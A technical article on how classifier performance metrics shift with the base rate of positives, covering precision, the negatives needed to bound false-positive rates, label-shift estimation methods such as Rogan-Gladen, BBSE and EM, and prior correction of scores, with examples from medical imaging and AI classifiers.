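The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true labels, and Cohen's kappa measures how far the two agree beyond chance. Both fall almost as steeply as precision when positives become rarer, although they have a reputation for handling rare positives well because they use all four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not depend on the base rate.

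Accuracy goes up, although the classifier is no better than before. It is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × specificity

As positives become rarer, accuracy approaches specificity. In Baygin and colleagues' example with a 1% base rate, a rule that flags nobody is 99% accurate, while a screening model that catches 80% of positives is 94.9% accurate.

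Readers of a published result can also solve this formula for the test set's base rate. If a report gives accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but not the make-up of the test set, the base rate was (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity), provided that sensitivity and specificity differ enough that rounding doesn't matter.

Some metrics that summarise all thresholds also change with the base rate, while others do not. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% leaves the area under the ROC curve at 0.866 but reduces average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, from 0.884 to 0.354.

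When a metric depends on the base rate, a shift in that rate can also change which of two models looks better. Brabec and colleagues show this for F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, and warn that researchers could pick the base rate at which their own method wins. For example, a more sensitive rival to their hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of positives with a false-positive rate of 5%. The rival has the higher F1 in a balanced test, 0.92 against 0.75, but the lower F1 at a base rate of 1%, 0.26 against 0.71.

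### Stable metrics can hide an unusable system

Reporting only the metrics that stay fixed as the base rate changes can mislead. Balanced accuracy ranks the more sensitive model first at every base rate, by 0.92 to 0.80, even though at 1% only 15% of that model's flags are correct, compared with 86% for the other model. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled Youden's index, so at this base rate it too weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm.

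The area under the ROC curve has a related problem. It averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but when positives are rare, only very low false-positive rates are usable. At a base rate of 0.1%, the bell-curve classifier, despite its high area of 0.92, would catch only 1.5% of positives if its threshold were set so that half of its flags were correct.

*Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of AI tools for detecting high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, calls this the "prevalence trap". Many published models have an area under the curve above 0.90 on artificially balanced data from a single hospital, but fewer than 1% of people in a screening programme have the disease. The review estimates that a model with 90% specificity will produce ten false positives for every true positive. That ratio is close to the best case, since it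 requires a base rate of 1% and nearly perfect sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1%, the model would produce about 100 false positives for every true positive at best.

### How many negatives a test needs

When positives are rare, the forecast depends heavily on a very small false-positive rate, which is hard to measure. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the highest rate that still meets a precision target:

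false-positive rate = sensitivity × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, a classifier can raise at most about 9 false alarms per million negatives and still meet a target precision of 50%.

Suppose the developer runs the classifier on n negatives and gets no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when n × f is about 3. A clean test on n negatives therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any false-positive rate above about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Ruling out rates above 9 in a million takes about 333,000 negatives without a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the same precision target would require only about 330.

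The figure of 333,000 negatives is a minimum, because it allows no false alarms. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per million, a third of the rate it needs to meet, would still have a 63% chance of raising at least one in a test of this size. Allowing for one false alarm requires about 527,000 negatives.

A test with no false positives also gives only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The uncertainty in an estimate of precision depends on the relative errors in sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Brabec and colleagues prove that the range of possible precision is never wider than the larger of these two relative errors, whatever the base rate. If both rates are known to within 20% of their values, the possible values of precision span at most 20 percentage points. Estimating a false-positive rate to within 20% takes roughly 100 observed false positives, which requires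 about 11 million negatives if the rate is 9 per million.

Positives are less of a problem. If a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 positives, its sensitivity is between about 88% and 92%. A test with 1,000 positives and 333,000 negatives would have a base rate 300 times higher than the real one, but that doesn't need fixing. Matching the real ratio would mean either keeping only three positives, far too few to measure sensitivity, or collecting 100 million negatives. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) accepts that the true ratio often can't be matched and suggests adjusting precision by formula instead. Brabec and colleagues go further and argue against matching the ratio if it means discarding cases, because the formula corrects for the wrong ratio but nothing can replace the lost data.

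Collecting the negatives may take little work. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 333,000 cases from the deployment population contains about three positives, so nearly every case is a negative. The developer can run the classifier on the whole sample and have experts check only the cases it flags. This method can't measure sensitivity, because the experts wouldn't see the positives that the classifier missed.

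The rule of three applies to independent cases. A third of a million video frames from a hundred cameras may contain little more information than a few hundred separate scenes. The negatives also have to resemble those the system will meet in deployment, which is a problem for tests on synthetic data. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In preliminary testing on synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of weapons queries with no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. If each prompt was either a weapons query or harmless, the accuracy formula implies that about 73% were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones.

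No false alarms in 80 cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned nuclear weapons, that rate would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms for each correct flag. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that, and a larger set of synthetic prompts still wouldn't measure the rate on real conversations.

Theory can sometimes replace some of the missing negatives. The detector studied by Huang and colleagues flagged two-minute price moves larger than ten standard deviations, but it used the standard deviation of one-second moves. Measured against the standard deviation of two-minute moves, the cut-off was only 0.9. A short calculation for a random walk gives the detector's 36% false-positive rate without any labelled cases. In a simulation with a base rate of 2%, this detector had a precision of 5%, compared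 with 88% for a correctly scaled detector with a cut-off of three standard deviations.

### Thirty medical imaging tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, by Godau and colleagues, provides the best broad evidence of what happens when developers skip this conversion. They collected 30 public classification tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, endoscopy videos and microscope images, with between 1,200 and 121,583 samples each. For every task they trained the same type of neural network, evaluated it on a balanced development test set, and set aside 30% of the data to represent deployment. They then drew subsets of the deployment data in which the ratio of the most common class to the rarest rose from 1:1 to 10:1.

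Calibration got steadily worse as the ratio grew. A standard correction that only makes all the scores more or less extreme was not enough, but one that also used the deployment base rates kept the calibration error close to zero.

On the 24 tasks with two classes, Godau and colleagues also tuned a threshold on the development test set for each of several metrics, including F1 and the Matthews correlation. These thresholds were no longer the best after the class ratio changed. Recalibrating the scores and then choosing the more likely class gave close to the lowest expected cost at every ratio. On average, it cut expected cost by 25% compared with using the uncorrected scores. Because they gave every error the same cost, this means a quarter fewer errors.

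The reported performance figures were just as fragile. The largest gaps between a metric's value in the balanced test and its value in deployment were:

| Metric | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Recalibration widened the largest gap for accuracy. This is expected, because a classifier adjusted to a population where one class dominates should be more accurate there than on a balanced set. Recalibration improves the decisions, but it can't make an accuracy figure from one population apply to another. Expected cost, calculated with the deployment base rates, gave a reliable forecast, even when the researchers deliberately added errors to those base rates.

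Few developers seem to take these steps. Of 53 papers published between January 2020 and early March 2023 that used any of the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters didn't report how they turned scores into decisions, and Godau and colleagues assume that most of them just chose the class with the highest score.

Some of the 25% gain probably has nothing to do with the shift, because neural networks are often badly calibrated even when the base rate hasn't changed, and the comparison was with no recalibration of any kind. The researchers also created the shift by resampling, which keeps the images within each class the same. A different scanner at a real hospital could change them, and the paper calls validation on local data indispensable. On the other hand, the gain could be larger in screening, where the rarer class usually makes up less than the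 9% of cases it has at a ratio of 10 to 1. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds evidence that the deployment base rates can be estimated accurately from the data, so the method doesn't require knowing them in advance.

### A gain produced by the cut-off

An unexamined threshold can also make a new method look better than it is. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) used large language models to estimate how strongly each feature predicts an outcome, and guided a logistic regression with those estimates. They compared it with an ordinary regression that pulls every coefficient towards zero. On a diabetes dataset, they trained both on patients aged 29 or younger, 21% of whom had the outcome, and tested them on older patients, 49.5% of whom had it.

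With the usual threshold of 0.5, the new method's F1 was 0.089 higher than the baseline's (95% interval 0.039 to 0.143). Four versions of the method showed statistically significant gains on each of two medical datasets. The researchers then chose a threshold for each model, including the baseline, using only the training population. This threshold was 0.25 for every model on the diabetes data and 0.33 on the heart-disease data. None of the eight gains was still statistically significant. The baseline's F1 on the older patients rose by 0.166 to 0.724, well above the new method's 0.647 at the 0.5 threshold.

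The baseline's probabilities were too low for the older patients, so many actual positives scored below 0.5. The new method produced more extreme probabilities, which moved more of them above 0.5. It ranked patients barely better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.780, compared with 0.773 for the baseline.

The rise in base rate that Langseth and colleagues blame made a poor threshold worse. A cut-off of 0.5 was already too high for F1 among the younger patients, so 0.25 gave the best F1 in that group before any model was applied to older patients.

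They advise tuning the threshold for every model, baselines included, and preferring scoring rules such as log loss, which reward accurate probabilities and need no threshold. The new method did improve log loss on the heart-disease data, by about 12% on average. Log loss is a fair way to compare two models on the same patients, but Baygin and colleagues list it among the measures that change with the base rate, so its value in one population does not predict its value in another.

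## Estimating the deployment base rate with few or no labels

Every forecast so far has used the deployment base rate, but the people running a classifier rarely know it. They can look it up, measure it by labelling cases, or infer it from the classifier's output.

### Outside figures and random audits

The easiest estimate to get is an existing count, such as a disease registry, a crime survey or an earlier audit. It applies only if it covers the same kind of cases and defines a positive in the same way. The HIV infection rates cited by Swets and colleagues differed by a factor of 1,500 between low-risk blood donors and visitors to methadone clinics, so a national average would have been badly wrong for both. Many published counts also come from an imperfect test, so they are flag rates and need correcting too. An outside figure is therefore most useful as a rough check on an estimate made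 from deployment data.

In a random audit, the operator draws cases at random from the deployment population, has experts label them and uses the share of positives as the estimate. This method needs no assumption about how deployment differs from testing, but it can take many labels. At a base rate of 1%, an audit of 1,000 cases finds about ten positives, and finding exactly ten gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. Reducing the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) to a fifth of the base rate takes about 25 positives, which means 2,500 labels at a base rate of 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%. The labels also have to be very accurate. If the experts wrongly mark one negative in a hundred as positive, the estimate for a true base rate of 1% will be about 2%.

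### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate can be observed without labels, and under prior shift it can be used to estimate the base rate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia predictor developed when 0.1% of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. If it detects half of all cases, its false-positive rate must be about 0.05%. Nearly all the January flags are therefore real cases, but they are only half of the total, so the true rate is about 9.9%.

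The general formula comes from writing the flag rate as a mixture of the two classes, with b for the unknown base rate:

flag rate = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

Solving for b gives:

b = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The flag rate would equal the false-positive rate if no cases were positive, and the sensitivity if all cases were. The formula estimates the base rate by calculating what fraction of the way the observed flag rate lies from the first value to the second. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to epidemiological work from 1966.

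*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how many add-on skills for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. The detector flagged 26.1% of skills. On 200 skills with known labels, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 82.5% and its false-positive rate was 5.8%. The corrected estimate is 26.5%. The correction is small more because of the base rate than because of the low false-positive rate, which is the paper's explanation. With these error rates, misses and false alarms cancel out when 25% of skills are vulnerable. If only 1% were vulnerable, the detector would still flag 6.6% of skills.

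Black box shift estimation (BBSE), the method that Lipton and colleagues propose, extends the formula to any number of classes. It starts from a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to cases of each true class. Here is an invented one for a message filter:

| True class | Labelled ordinary | Labelled spam | Labelled threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 8% | 2% |
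| Spam | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Threat | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In deployment, the filter labels 82.2% of messages ordinary, 14.4% spam and 3.4% threats. Each of these shares gives one equation. For threats, 3.4% equals 2% of the true ordinary share, plus 5% of the true spam share, plus 60% of the true threat share. Solving the three equations gives true shares of 90% ordinary, 8% spam and 2% threats.

BBSE works with inaccurate and badly calibrated classifiers as long as its equations have a single solution. They have no single solution if the classifier treats two classes identically. In the two-class case, sensitivity then equals the false-positive rate, so the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable even when the two rates are only close.

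Sampling error can also push the flag rate below the false-positive rate, which makes the estimate negative. It is then usually reported as zero. Even a flag rate of zero limits how high the failure rate can be, provided the sensitivity is known. For example, if a judge catches 20% of failures and flags none of 1,000 cases, the failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge checking conversations with transaction agents flagged nothing in one batch, and concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative. That conclusion is too strong when the sensitivity is known, but the paper's own figures can't be combined in this way. Its sensitivity of about 20% was measured per type of failure, while its flag rate counted turns of conversation, and the formula needs both in the same unit.

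### Using the scores themselves

A flag records only whether a score was above the threshold. Saerens and colleagues use all the scores, with an iterative method called expectation-maximisation (EM). It needs a model that outputs probabilities and the base rate those probabilities were built on, b₀. The first guess for the new base rate is b₀ itself. Each round then has two steps. The first rescales every case's original probability p to the current guess b:

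new p = (b/b₀ × p) / [b/b₀ × p + (1 − b)/(1 − b₀) × (1 − p)]

The second step averages the new probabilities over all the cases, and that average becomes the next guess. Here are three rounds on five cases, for a model built at a base rate of 50%:

| Original probability | Round 1 (guess 50%) | Round 2 (guess 42%) | Round 3 (guess 37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
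| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Average, used as the next guess | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The original probabilities average 42%, which suggests that positives are rarer than in training. But those probabilities assumed a base rate of 50%, so they are too high. The next round rescales them to a base rate of 42%, which lowers them, and their average falls again. The estimates settle at about 29%, where the average of the rescaled probabilities equals the base rate used to rescale them. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues worried that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves that the likelihood is concave, which rules this out.

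To test the method, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two artificial classes and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different base rates. They compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, the same correction that BBSE uses. These are averages over ten runs:

| True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
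| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods' estimates are biased towards the training set's base rate of 50%, though EM's are less so. The comparison probably understates how well the confusion-matrix method can perform, because the researchers measured the network's error rates on its own training cases, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new ones. At a true base rate of 10%, the network got about 10% of test cases wrong. If it erred equally often in both classes, it would have flagged about 18% of them, so the confusion-matrix method seems to have corrected almost nothing. The error rates used for the correction should come from cases the model was not trained on.

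EM was also closer than the confusion matrix on two of three medical datasets with a true base rate of 20%. It gave 24.8% for diabetes and 18.0% for breast cancer, while the confusion matrix gave 31.3% and 26.2%. On liver disorders, the confusion matrix was closer, at 21.5% against 24.6% for EM.

### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats each score as a probability, so it gives wrong estimates when the scores are not calibrated. In the bell-curve example, suppose a model trained on the balanced population outputs only two scores, one for cases above the threshold of 1 and one for cases below it. The calibrated scores are 0.84 and 0.16. If an overconfident model outputs 0.90 and 0.10 instead, EM estimates a base rate of 8.2% when the true rate is 1%. More unlabelled cases would not correct this, because the error comes from the model's scores.

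*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* tests how calibration affects EM's accuracy on ten classes of small photographs, using the squared error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. Under the most severe shift, with samples of 8,000, EM on raw neural-network scores had a median error of 0.0080, about nine times that of a version of BBSE that uses average scores. Temperature scaling, the standard correction that makes all scores more or less extreme, reduced EM's error only to 0.0069. Adding a separate constant for each class, which can correct a model that systematically overpredicts some classes, reduced it to 0.0002, about a quarter of the error of that version of BBSE. For two classes, the combined correction is equivalent to fitting a slope and an intercept to the log-odds of the scores on held-out labelled cases.

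The benefit was less consistent on photographs of diabetic eye disease. This calibration cut EM's error from 0.057 to 0.010 in the largest samples when the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, but it made almost no difference when the share fell to 50%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that EM and BBSE both find the class shares that best reproduce the distribution of the classifier's outputs in deployment. BBSE uses only the predicted class or an average score, while EM can use the full score. When EM was given only the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as BBSE, so its advantage comes from the extra detail in the scores. The paper also splits EM's error into a part that shrinks as unlabelled cases accumulate and a part due to miscalibration, which more cases don't reduce.

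*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method that relies less on the model's calibration but more on its accuracy. The method first counts the classes among the cases on which the model is most confident. It then takes the rest in order of confidence, rescaling each case's scores to match the running count and adding its most likely class to that count. On the photograph benchmark under severe shift, with bias-corrected scores and 2,500 held-out cases, its error was about a third lower than EM's. With uncalibrated scores, a refined version of BBSE beat both.

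The method assumes that the model classifies most cases confidently and correctly, so it is unsuitable for rare classes that overlap with common ones. In the bell-curve example at a base rate of 1%, few actual positives get a probability above 50%. Even if the running count reached the correct 1%, the final count would be only about 0.15%.

### Why rare classes are hard

At a base rate of 1%, the bell-curve classifier with a threshold of 1 flags 16.55% of cases. The formula subtracts the false-positive rate measured in the test, 15.87%, and estimates the base rate from the remaining 0.68 points. If the false-positive rate in deployment is one point higher than in the test, the flag rate rises to 17.54% and the estimate to about 2.5%. If it is one point lower, the estimate is negative. An error in the false-positive rate moves the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity,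 because there are 99 negatives for every positive.

Even with exact error rates, sampling error is large. For n unlabelled cases:

standard error = √[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n] / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 10,000 cases and a threshold of 1, this is 0.37/0.683, or 0.54 percentage points, which is more than half the base rate. Labelling about 330 random cases would give an equally precise estimate.

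A stricter threshold improves the estimate, and the operator can use one for estimation without changing the threshold used for decisions. The last column below shows how far the estimate moves if the false-positive rate is a tenth higher than assumed, for example 17.5% instead of 15.9%.

| Threshold | Flag rate | Standard error | Effect of a false-positive rate one tenth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
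| 1 | 16.5% | 0.54 points | +2.3 points |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.34 points | +0.47 points |
| 2.5 | 0.92% | 0.32 points | +0.20 points |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.34 points | +0.08 points |
| 3.5 | 0.09% | 0.45 points | +0.03 points |

The threshold of 3 misses 84% of positives, which would be unacceptable for most decisions. It gives a better estimate of the base rate because false alarms make up almost half of the cases it flags, rather than 95%. The standard error rises again above a threshold of about 2.5 because too few positives score high enough to be counted. The best threshold also depends on the base rate being estimated, so it's safer to choose one using a rough prior guess of that rate than to try several and keep the most convenient estimate.

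Maximum likelihood does better still. With perfectly calibrated scores, its standard error on the same 10,000 cases is 0.25 points, about what you would get by labelling 1,600 of them at random. Garg and colleagues tested it on two bell curves with the same separation, where one class made up 1% of cases, and it had the lowest error at every sample size. But they supplied the true probabilities, and a real model's calibration is hardest to check at the high scores that matter most here.

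### Confidence intervals

These standard errors are calculated as if sensitivity and the false-positive rate were known exactly, but both are estimated from a finite test. If the test contained 1,000 negatives, uncertainty about the false-positive rate would add a standard error of 1.7 points at a threshold of 1, far more than the 0.54 points from the unlabelled sample. The extra labels should therefore go mostly to negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to AI judges, proposes dividing labels between the classes adaptively to narrow the confidence interval.

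Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated the effect of ignoring this uncertainty. The scores followed two bell curves with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, and the model learned from 100 labelled cases before estimating a base rate of 20% from 500 unlabelled ones. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 90% of the time did so only 64% to 75% of the time. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the labelled and unlabelled cases and recalculates the estimate, raised this to between 91% and 95%. The bootstrapped intervals were wider, at 12 to 17 percentage points instead of 7 to 8.

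The resampling should match how the data were collected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often items from different reviewers are similar, using a classifier with 3 false positives among 94 labelled negatives. It resamples whole papers, since pairs from the same paper are not independent, and redraws the classifier's error rates each time. A simple bootstrap is also misleading when a small test contains no errors of one kind. If a classifier misses none of 20 positives, the bootstrap treats its sensitivity as exactly 100%, although the true value may be lower. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing each rate from a Bayesian distribution that allows for misses not seen in the test.

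Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upward. At a true base rate of 0.1%, the bell-curve classifier with a threshold of 1 and 10,000 cases gives a negative estimate about 43% of the time. Reporting those estimates as zero raises the average to 0.27%, nearly three times the true rate. Anyone averaging weekly estimates should use the original estimates, including the negative ones.

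### Making a few labels go further

The classifier can also help to choose which cases to label. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 labels to spend at a base rate of 1%, and takes 500 at random from cases scoring at least 1 and 500 from the rest. On average, the first group contains about 25 positives and the second about one. The raw share, 2.6%, is far too high because the audit deliberately oversampled high scores. Weighting each group by its share of the population fixes this:

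16.5% × 25.4/500 + 83.5% × 0.95/500 = 0.84% + 0.16% = 1.0%

The standard error is 0.23 points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 labels drawn entirely at random, so a random audit would need about 1,870 labels to match this precision. The estimate is still fragile because each positive found in the low-scoring group adds 0.17 points, five times as much as one in the high-scoring group. Nearly four in ten such audits would find no positives in the low-scoring group.

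Devoting a larger share of the labels to high-scoring cases finds more positives but does not necessarily improve the estimate. If the auditor splits the labels evenly between cases above and below a score of 2, the audit finds about 93 positives, compared with ten in a random sample. Yet the standard error is still 0.31 points, because half of all positives score below 2, and the auditor has only 500 labels for that group, which makes up 97% of the population.

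Another option is to draw the audit at random and adjust it afterwards. One such method, a form of prediction-powered inference described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the formula:

estimate = share of positives in the audit + λ × (flag rate among all cases − flag rate in the audit)

If the audit contains a smaller share of flagged cases than the population, the second term raises the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. The estimate stays valid even if the classifier is poor, but the correction reduces the variance only slightly when positives are rare. In the bell-curve example at a 1% base rate, it reduces the variance by 3% with a threshold of 1, and even perfectly calibrated scores would reduce it by only about 16%. Choosing the 1,000 cases by score, as above, reduces it by 47%.

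Reusing an old audit is riskier. An operator might estimate this month's base rate by applying last month's precision, and the share of positives among last month's unflagged cases, to this month's flag rate. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, call this the calibration estimator. It is more accurate than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the labelled cases are a random sample of the current population, but under prior shift it has a bias that a larger audit can't remove.

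The bias can hide nearly all of a change. Suppose the bell-curve classifier's base rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The flag rate rises only from 16.5% to 17.2%, and applying last month's precision gives an estimate of 1.03%. Using precision from the balanced test set would be even worse, giving an estimate of 27% when the true rate is 1%. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this bias by using sensitivity and the false-positive rate instead. Meertens and colleagues still prefer the calibration estimator when the classifier is weak or the shift is very small, because its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

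Many organisations label only the cases their system flags, because reviewers already look at those. These labels measure precision, which is about 5% in the running example. Using precision as the base rate would give an estimate five times too high. Multiplying precision by the flag rate gives the share of all cases that are both flagged and positive, 0.84%, which leaves out the positives the system missed. At a threshold of 3, the same calculation would give 0.16%.

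Dividing by the sensitivity from the test corrects for the misses:

b = flag rate × precision / sensitivity

Here precision comes from fresh labels, so the formula doesn't use the false-positive rate. If that rate rises by one percentage point, the estimate stays at 1%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate rises to about 2.5%. With 500 labelled flagged cases and a known sensitivity, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points. But the formula fails if sensitivity has changed. If spammers find a wording that the filter misses, flagged positives become rarer and the estimated base rate falls, even if the amount of spam is the same or rising. Detecting this requires labels from unflagged cases.

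## Correcting the scores or moving the threshold

An operator with an estimate of the deployment base rate can either rescale the scores so that they are right for the new population or leave the scores alone and move the threshold. Rescaling the scores is called prior correction.

### Prior correction

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a case's odds of being positive equal the prior odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its features. Under prior shift the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the prior odds change. If b₀ is the base rate behind the original scores, dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves:

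new odds = old odds × [b/(1 − b)] / [b₀/(1 − b₀)]

When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, every case's odds shrink by a factor of 99. This is why the probability for a raw score of 2 in the bell-curve example fell from 88% to 7%. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, and on that scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

new logit = old logit + logit(b) − logit(b₀)

Every case moves by the same constant, which is −4.6 here.

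Elkan proves the same result for probabilities, in the form the EM method uses to rescale them. The theorem assumes that only the base rate has changed. Its proof needs only the ratio between how common a set of features is among negatives and among positives, which can be recovered from the old probability. The theorem concerns true probabilities, so miscalibrated scores will still be miscalibrated after the correction. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, notes that a special case for logistic regression was known by 1979.

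The correction never changes the order of the cases, so moving the threshold can always produce the same decisions as correcting the scores. In the running example, a threshold of 0.84 on the old scores flags the same cases as 0.05 on the corrected ones. The operator must use only one of the two methods, because applying the 0.84 threshold to corrected scores would catch only 1.7% of positives.

Correcting the scores is better than moving the threshold when people read the scores as probabilities, or when different cases need different cut-offs, as with Elkan's card issuer. It is also better when cases from several populations share one review queue. The same uncorrected score corresponds to a different probability in each population, so ranking by uncorrected scores puts the wrong cases at the top.

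Moving the threshold is better when the score was never an accurate probability. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such a model, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. Moving the threshold may also be the only option if the software doesn't let users change the scores.

With three or more classes, correcting the scores and moving the threshold are no longer interchangeable. Prior correction multiplies each class's probability by a different factor, which can change the most likely class, and moving a threshold on the original top score can't reproduce that change.

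### Why temperature scaling is not enough

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. A case with a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature. It should move to 0.01 when the base rate falls from 50% to 1%. No other case can cross 0.5. At a base rate of 1%, the scores learned on the balanced population average 23%, and no temperature can bring that average below 16.5%, the share of cases that started above 0.5.

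An added constant solves this. Platt scaling, in the version that works on logits, fits a slope and an intercept to labelled cases:

new logit = slope × old logit + intercept

The slope corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the intercept corrects them for the base rate. Prior correction sets the slope to 1 and calculates the intercept instead of fitting it, so it needs no labels. The need for an intercept also explains why Godau and colleagues got good calibration only from a method that used the deployment base rates.

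In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested seven models on five text-classification datasets. In 31 of the 35 combinations, base-rate shift raised calibration error more for temperature-scaled scores than for raw scores.

### Implicit priors

Prior correction needs the right b₀, which is not always the share of positives in the training data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) notes that developers often balance the training set because accuracy rewards a model that always predicts the common class. They discard negatives, duplicate positives, or give each positive more weight during training. The model then tends to learn probabilities for a population in which half the cases are positive. This 50% is its implicit prior, and its scores will be too high even if the deployment base rate matches that of the original data.

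Balancing the classes seems to bring little benefit. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence, including *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022). Van den Goorbergh and colleagues balanced the data for logistic regression in several ways, and each made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer class. Balancing did not improve the area under the ROC curve, and moving the threshold gave just as good a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

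Elkan provides a formula for deliberately rebalancing the training data. To make a standard cut-off of 0.5 behave like a cut-off of 0.05, the developer multiplies the number of negative examples by 1/19. But for the decision-tree and Bayesian methods in the paper, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold explicitly instead.

Not every classifier has an implicit prior of 50%. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained two kinds of decision-tree ensemble on five datasets and measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without balancing and 0.058 with class weights, but 0.186 when Liu discarded negatives until the classes were equal. On a dataset with 1.4% positives, discarding negatives raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mostly blames the small training set that remained, about 50 cases, because another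 balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. Since both samples were balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the implicit prior.

Prior correction also failed for SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. It slightly increased the average gap, from 0.090 to 0.096, while recalibrating on held-out labelled cases reduced it to 0.026. According to Liu, prior correction failed because the artificial cases change what positives look like as well as how many there are.

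Measuring the implicit prior is therefore safer than inferring it from the training recipe. The developer can take held-out labelled cases from the original population and find the constant that must be added to every logit to make the average score equal the share of positives. If the constant is close to zero, b₀ is that share.

### EchoNext-Mini

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of scores on the wrong scale. EchoNext-Mini is a public model that takes an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), together with the patient's age, sex and some standard measurements, and gives twelve probabilities, one for each of eleven heart conditions and one for having any of them. Its developers trained it on patients at a New York hospital. Otabor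 and colleagues applied it unchanged to 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, all of whom had a heart ultrasound within a year of the electrocardiogram.

Aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was present in 5.1% of these patients, but the model's average predicted risk was 40.4%. Across the eleven conditions, base rates ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%, while average predictions stayed between 28% and 42%. For all eleven, the squared error was larger than if the model had given every patient the average risk.

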